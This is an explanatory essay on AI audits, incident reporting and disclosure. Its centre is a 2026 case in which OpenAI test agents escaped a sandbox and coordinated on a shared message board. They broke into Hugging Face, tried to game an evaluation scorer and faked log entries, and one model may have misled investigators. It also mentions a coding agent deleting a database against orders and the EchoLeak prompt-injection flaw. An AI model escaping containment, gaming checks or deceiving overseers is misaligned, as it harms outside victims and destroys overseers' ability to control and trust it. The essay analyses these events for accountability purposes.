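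Even a certificate based on tests covers only the setup that was tested. If the assistant passed with read-only access to a mailbox and the buyer then lets it send messages, the tests did not cover the most dangerous part of the new setup. The buyer should ask for the report behind the certificate, because the logo does not show the scope or number of tests. None of these certificates shows that the underlying model is free of severe risk, since that would require evidence about the model's abilities and its developer's practices.

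### Objections to auditing, and the replies

One objection is that audits turn into box-ticking. The travel company could satisfy its auditor by having a safety engineer approve 200 changes without reading them. To guard against this, Brundage and colleagues want auditors to choose their own measures and to prevent companies from preparing for the exact test. An auditor who can interview the engineer and examine a few changes in depth has a good chance of noticing the problem, unlike one who is paid a fixed fee to match signatures to dates.

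The shortage of experts that limits embedded assessments also limits audits. Brundage and colleagues suggest that a lead auditor could hire specialists in security or biology. The Illinois Act allows this, since an auditor needs only experience of employing or contracting with people who understand the safety of frontier models. An accounting firm could therefore qualify by contracting with such experts. This makes better use of existing specialists but does not increase their number.

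The cost of an audit matters less for large developers than for small ones. Brundage and colleagues very roughly estimate $300,000 to $600,000 for a level 1 audit, $1 million or more for level 2, and several million a year for levels 3 and 4. A $1 million audit would cost the smallest developer that Illinois covers 0.2% of its revenue. The cheapest level 1 audit would cost a start-up with $3 million in revenue 10% of that revenue. Small companies that build agents on other developers' models probably need a cheaper check, limited to their own tools, permissions and filters.

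The most serious objection is that a favourable audit may make people trust a system more than the evidence justifies, as credit ratings did before 2008. Illinois may publish a list of compliant developers, and many readers will take "compliant" to mean "safe". The risk grows if an audit also protects a company in court. Under an early version of SB 813, courts would have presumed that the developer of a certified model had taken reasonable care, according to CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026). The enacted version makes an audit under a recognised standard relevant to a lawsuit but not conclusive, so injured customers can still show that the auditor missed something.

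Brundage and colleagues' main reply is that auditors should publish the level of assurance, the assumptions and the conditions under which a finding lapses. In their example of a level 1 conclusion, the auditor found no evidence of a particular dangerous ability in three weeks of testing through ordinary queries. A careful reader can tell from that wording how little the auditor saw, but the wording will help only if companies repeat it when they advertise the result.

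## Incidents as a test of earlier assessments

Outsiders can use evaluations and audits to examine a risk assessment before anything has gone wrong. After an incident, they can also compare the assessment with what happened. To do this, they need to find what the developer had published beforehand, establish the facts of the incident, work out which assumption failed, and see whether the developer's next assessment changed.

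A single incident rarely proves an estimate wrong, but it can be strong evidence. Suppose one analyst puts the yearly chance of a serious breach at 1% and another at 20%. A breach is 20 times as likely under the second estimate, so it would be strong evidence for that estimate over the first. A year without a breach would be much weaker evidence for the first. If a developer wrote only that the risk was "low", it can still make that claim after a breach because it never gave a probability.

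### What OpenAI had published before the breach

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. A month earlier, OpenAI had announced that its GPT-5.6 Sol model did not reach "Critical", the highest level of cyber capability in its safety framework. Sol had found bugs in two web browsers but had not on its own turned them into a complete attack under the conditions tested. OpenAI added that benchmarks could not capture every way people might use a model or combine it with other tools.

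OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (9 July 2026) adds that Sol and the smaller Terra had been "unable to carry out autonomous, end-to-end attacks against hardened targets". It also warns that the new models went beyond users' requests more often than GPT-5.5 did, though still rarely.

METR had also tested Sol. METR measures a model's ability by how long a human would need for the tasks that the model completes half the time. METR (2026) reported on 26 June that once it discarded Sol's attempts to cheat, it had no data for several of the longest tasks. It estimated 71 hours, with a margin of error from 13 to 11,400 hours, and did not consider the estimate robust. METR had focused on Sol's abilities rather than its alignment, so it treated the cheating mainly as an obstacle to measurement. With hindsight, the cheating was a more useful warning than the estimate.

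### From the first warning to the disclosure

The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test in which an agent tries to exploit a known flaw in a piece of software. OpenAI had switched off its cyber filters to measure the models' full ability. Each agent worked in a sandbox, an environment without direct internet access, but all could fetch software packages from one internal server. OpenAI describes this sequence of events in its technical report of 26 August.

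| 2026 | What agents did | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|---|
| May | Stuck on training tasks with missing files, they left notes for one another on the package server. By 26 May some had reached the internet through it | Around 26 May, an internal team saw notes and forbidden internet access |
| 26–27 June | They took administrator control of the server | A monitor raised an alert. Staff traced it to ExploitGym and advised that the run could continue |
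| 4–7 July | Their heavy use crashed the server | Staff found the takeover, rebuilt the server, closed the routes they had found and resumed testing |
| 8–9 July | They reached the internet by new routes and set up a new message board | OpenAI completed the GPT-5.6 system card |
| 11–13 July | They broke into Hugging Face | OpenAI did not notice |
| 19–21 July | They took control of more of OpenAI's own systems | A new alert led staff to the breach, and OpenAI disclosed it on 21 July |

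At Hugging Face, the agents ran code on 41 production workers (server processes), copied four private code repositories and gained administrator-level access to a group of servers. Hugging Face later reconstructed more than 17,000 recorded events, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026).

OpenAI invited METR and Redwood Research to investigate the agents' behaviour. The resulting report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), found that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on the board, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. Roughly 95% of the agents involved ran a research model that OpenAI never intended to release, and about 5% ran Sol.

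### Which assumptions failed

The breach does not clearly contradict what OpenAI had written about Sol in the system card. The research model, which is about the same size as Sol, carried out most of the breach. One Sol agent did run code on a Hugging Face worker, but only by reproducing an exploit that another agent had developed. It then tried to get wider access, and Hugging Face's systems denied it.

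But the card did not cover the research model, because OpenAI writes system cards for models it releases. OpenAI's claim about Sol also did not cover hundreds of agents sharing discoveries. Wijk and colleagues think the group reached several milestones that a single agent of similar ability probably could not have, partly because some agents risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the others.

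OpenAI had also assumed that agents without direct internet access could not reach outsiders. The shared server let them reach the internet as well as communicate. When staff rebuilt the server in early July, they closed the routes they knew about, but agents were back on the internet about a day after testing resumed.

Another assumption was that the tasks were solvable. OpenAI's models had never produced a correct answer to 198 of the 898 ExploitGym tasks, or 22%. These made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up as a solved one. The test's creators estimate that 30% to 40% of the tasks cannot be solved in the intended way. That is more than the 22% the models never solved, so models may have reached some of their "correct" answers by other means.

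The most serious failure was in the response to warnings. The monitor worked on 27 June, and the staff who investigated understood that agents were using the server to communicate and to reach other parts of the network, but they let the run continue. Even after the crash in July, the leaders responsible for handling incidents did not grasp the significance of the message board. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) gives the same interpretation of the technical report, and OpenAI accepts that it could have acted sooner on some early signals.

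### Why the agents attacked Hugging Face

OpenAI describes the attack as an attempt to find or steal solutions to the test. Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the automatic scorer worked. Within hours, the agents had found a way to generate the expected answer to any task. They held back from using it because they expected the scorer to check their records and reject answers obtained in the wrong way. OpenAI had never switched on such a check, so much of the attack was an effort to get around a safeguard that was not in place. Hiding the answers better might not have prevented the attack.

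A Hugging Face employee who helped write the company's analysis told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". This is only partly reassuring, since Wijk and colleagues found that agents joined the attack because they thought it would help the group, even though they recognised it as unethical and outside their task.

### What the investigators could and could not see

The three investigators spent six days at OpenAI over three visits, spoke with nine of its researchers and used about $400,000 of free computing credits. They had the messages from the main board and about 1,300 records of individual agents, including the agents' unedited reasoning.

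| Limit on the investigation | What it leaves uncertain |
|---|---|
| OpenAI agreed to seven questions about the period from 26 June to 13 July | How the behaviour arose in training, how common it was, and whether OpenAI's safeguards and fixes are adequate |
| Nobody could query the research model, which OpenAI had locked away | Whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances |
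| OpenAI supplied all the data | What the missing records contain, though the team estimates that it had over 90% of the relevant activity |
| Agents had faked some entries in about 7% of the records | Whether subtler fakes escaped notice |
| AI agents did much of the analysis | Whether the examples the team read were typical and correctly described |

OpenAI first supplied about 285 records, which it had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. The investigators pointed out the limits of that sample, and OpenAI later provided almost 1,200 records chosen by a broader search. To check how complete the new set was, the investigators picked 100 messages at random and tried to find the agent that had written each one.

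The team used Sol for the analysis, although Sol had taken part in the attack. Sol overlooked a large amount of data for one draft chart. When an agent used stolen credentials to submit a malicious code change, Sol's summary did not make clear that the agent was being deceptive. The team could not rule out that Sol had lied to them. The number of messages is fairly reliable because it comes from the server's files, but the account of the agents' motives depends more on which excerpts Sol selected.

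OpenAI could redact any non-public information except the general scope and terms of the work. The investigators say that OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions except what they note in the report. They also admit that they worried about discouraging other companies from inviting outsiders in, which affected some of their editorial decisions.

Readers have only OpenAI's account of the causes in training. The company reviewed old training records and found that cheating and probing of the surrounding systems had increased during training because they sometimes earned rewards. This explanation is plausible and is an admission against OpenAI's interest, but Wijk and colleagues did not see OpenAI's report before publication and did not check its claims.

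### Whether the next assessment changed

OpenAI did not change its main capability rating for Sol. According to the system card for the August release, the company still treated that version as "High" in cybersecurity, one level below Critical. This is defensible, given Sol's small part in the breach.

OpenAI has since created a test that measures how often agents attack outside systems while taking ExploitGym. In preliminary results, the rate was more than a hundred times lower when the agents ran with the instructions and software that customers get. But GPT-6 Astra later did better than Sol on one of OpenAI's own tests of staying within scope and worse in AISI's simulation, so a test modelled on a past incident may miss later ones.

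The largest changes were in company practice. OpenAI had monitored agents' reasoning mainly in internal coding work, and it has since extended this monitoring to training and evaluations. It now expects staff to pause an activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that a severe alert is false. OpenAI says its current monitor would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach, but this claim is weakened by the fact that OpenAI expanded the monitoring after learning what to look for. Staff also let the run continue in June despite having an alert. Outsiders could check the new rule by looking at how staff respond to real alerts.

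OpenAI also revised its public account of the breach as it learned more. In *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, Dubach records several updates, including one reporting that the agents used four accounts on outside services. Anyone who compares predictions with outcomes therefore needs dated copies of both the predictions and the accounts of what happened.

### Other breaches and who disclosed them

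Agents also accessed a Medicare portal in June, but the public learned of it only in September. NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026) reports that Anthropic and Meta both found that their systems had hacked into places they shouldn't have. Anadolu Agency reported in July that Anthropic's models had broken into three organisations during badly configured tests going back to April. The Meta case and one at Google involved Irregular, a contractor that also tests OpenAI's models. When several developers rely on the same contractor, a mistake in its setup can affect all of them.

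| Event | Who noticed | Who told the public | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents' notes and internet access at OpenAI, May | An OpenAI team, by about 26 May | OpenAI, in August | More than two months |
| Takeover of OpenAI's package server, 26 June | OpenAI's staff, on 5 July, after the server crashed | OpenAI, in August | More than a month |
| Break-in at Hugging Face, from 11 July | Hugging Face | Hugging Face on 16 July. OpenAI identified its models on 21 July | 5 days, and 10 days for the source |
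| Break-ins at three organisations, from April | Anthropic | Anthropic, on 30 July | About three months or more for the earliest |

The fastest disclosure came from a victim, Hugging Face, which reported the attack publicly and to law enforcement before it knew who was responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. Four events are too few to establish that victims generally disclose faster, but they might, because an attacked company has its own logs and must answer to its customers. When nobody outside the developer notices an incident, disclosure depends on the developer.

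OpenAI disclosed its role one day after finding the connection, so most of the delay came from slow detection. AISI's testers were faster but still took three days to notice that agents in their own July runs were acting on the live internet.

### California's lawsuit

On 16 November 2026 California sued OpenAI. According to NPR, the state alleges that OpenAI has acknowledged losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, which California says is more than OpenAI has disclosed publicly or outside researchers have found. California also accuses OpenAI of misleading the public about the safety of its products, obstructing the state's investigation and discouraging employees from speaking up. TheWrap's *California Sues OpenAI Over Alleged AI Cyberattacks, Safety Failures* adds that the complaint describes unauthorised access to foreign government databases containing health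 information.

No court has ruled on these allegations. OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, told NPR that the suit appeared to single out the company over a problem that every major AI lab has identified. He said OpenAI had engaged constructively with the attorney general's office and would continue to do so. The statement NPR quotes does not address the figure of 80.

Much of the case concerns what OpenAI should have expected. The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) quotes the attorney general's office as calling the breach "entirely foreseeable". The warnings in May, June and early July are evidence that OpenAI could have expected further escapes from the sandbox, but weaker evidence that it could have foreseen hundreds of agents attacking another company. California is asking for money and changes to OpenAI's practices. If the case proceeds,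 the state may be able to obtain internal records that OpenAI would not have chosen to share with an evaluator.

### Failures in products people already use

Most of these breaches happened during tests. Evidence about ordinary use comes from vulnerability reports, which describe exploitable flaws, and incident reports, which describe harm that occurred or nearly occurred.

Researchers often register software flaws in the CVE list, a public catalogue that numbers each one. In June 2025 the security company Aim Security described EchoLeak (CVE-2025-32711), a flaw that could have let a single email make the assistant Microsoft 365 Copilot leak company data without the user clicking on anything. Microsoft fixed it and said no customers had been affected. A report like this can refute a claim that a safeguard stops all such attacks, but it does not show how often anyone has attacked real users.

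Incident reports show that a failure can happen in ordinary use, but they are a selective record. In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, a customer of the software company Replit, reported that its coding agent had deleted his live database after he had told it to change nothing. Cases like this one and the gym booking described earlier become public because someone complains and others find the story interesting. The AI Incident Database, a public collection of such cases, relies heavily on press reports. It probably misses many smaller failures, such as a trip booked for the wrong day, because the traveller is likely just to ask for a refund.

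Developers could supply better evidence by publishing forecasts that later data can contradict. Before releasing Sol, OpenAI took past ChatGPT conversations, had Sol write the final reply in each, and counted the replies that broke its content rules. It predicted, for example, that 8.6 of every 100,000 replies would violate its harassment policy. OpenAI also applied the method to GPT-5.5, for which it already had real data. The simulated rates were typically off by a factor of 1.2, with larger errors for rarer violations.

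OpenAI could not fairly check the forecasts it made before GPT-5.5's release because it had since changed its method. It has promised to prioritize such checks. These forecasts concern what the model writes, but a developer could also forecast the rates of wrong purchases or unwanted deletions, then publish the actual rates six months later.

### What incident counts cannot show

Suppose people use an assistant for *n* sessions, a share *r* of which end in an incident. If the developer detects a share *d* of the incidents and discloses a share *p* of those it detects, the expected public count is

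*n* × *r* × *d* × *p*.

If use of an assistant doubles and a new monitor catches twice the share of incidents, the number of reported incidents will quadruple even though the assistant is no more dangerous. OpenAI's expanded monitoring could raise its count in this way, so a rise in its reported incidents might be a good sign. A low count could mean that a product is safe, that few people use it, or that the developer isn't looking for incidents.

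The figure of 80 has all these problems. The public does not know how many test runs OpenAI carried out, or what counts as losing control. The Hugging Face breach could count as one incident or as 700. Treating each agent as a separate failure would be misleading, because the agents influenced one another. Wijk and colleagues looked at 533 agents already active on the message board when the attack began, and found that over 90% quickly joined in. OpenAI's rivals have published no comparable total, so readers can't use the figure to tell whether OpenAI is worse than they are.

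Test settings distort the rate further. The agents that attacked Hugging Face had impossible tasks, reduced safeguards and, in some cases, far more time than customers' agents get. The hundredfold drop in OpenAI's later test suggests that these conditions matter a lot. Ordinary use has its own risks, though, because agents work with real mailboxes and people write vague requests.

### Who has to report what

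Developers' legal duties to report incidents mostly concern severe risk. California's SB 53 requires large developers to report a "critical safety incident" to the state within 15 days of discovering it, or within 24 hours if it poses an imminent danger of death or serious injury. These incidents include loss of control that causes death or injury. They also include a model deceiving its developer to evade controls in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk, unless this happens in a test designed to elicit it. The Hugging Face breach injured nobody, so OpenAI's duty to report it would depend on how one reads the deception provision.

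New York's RAISE Act will require developers to report incidents within 72 hours. Companies that follow the EU's Code of Practice promise a first report within five days for a serious cybersecurity breach and within two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure. Each deadline is counted from when the developer learns of the incident or has reason to believe it has happened, so a company with poor monitoring can report months after the event and still be on time.

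None of these rules covers a wrong booking. If an assistant leaks personal data, European data protection law generally requires the responsible company to tell the regulator within 72 hours. But this requirement applies to leaks of any kind and does not produce a record of how often assistants cause them.

According to The Decoder, METR wants companies to log their agents' misbehaviour systematically and investigate the most serious cases in depth, with independent researchers doing or at least reviewing the work. Charnock and colleagues add that investigators could start sooner if developers agreed terms of access before an incident. In the Hugging Face case, the two sides reached an agreement on 29 July, eight days after OpenAI's disclosure.

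### What a usable incident rate would need

To calculate an incident rate for the travel assistant, its developer would first need a fixed definition of an incident, such as a payment the user did not authorise. It would also need to publish the number of sessions in which the assistant could have made a payment, and keep test runs separate from customers' sessions. A rate for all sessions would look low if most of them involved only tasks without payments, such as checking the weather.

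The developer would also need to estimate how many incidents it misses. It could plant harmless test cases and count how many its monitors catch. Suppose the monitors catch 60% of the test cases and also find 12 real unauthorised payments in 40 million sessions. The best estimate of the total is 12 / 0.6 = 20 payments, or one in two million sessions. This assumes that real incidents are as easy to detect as planted ones.

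Customer complaints provide another check. If monitors find 60 incidents, customers report 40, and 12 appear on both lists, the monitors caught 30% of the incidents that customers reported. If they caught the same share of all incidents, there were about 60 / 0.3 = 200, although the two lists together contain only 88. The estimate will be too low if monitors and customers tend to notice the same incidents.

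Each entry should record when the incident happened, when the developer noticed it and when the public learned of it, along with the version, permissions and safeguards in use. Outsiders also need to be able to compare the published totals with the developer's logs, since a developer could lower its reported incident rate by reclassifying incidents or inflating the number of sessions.
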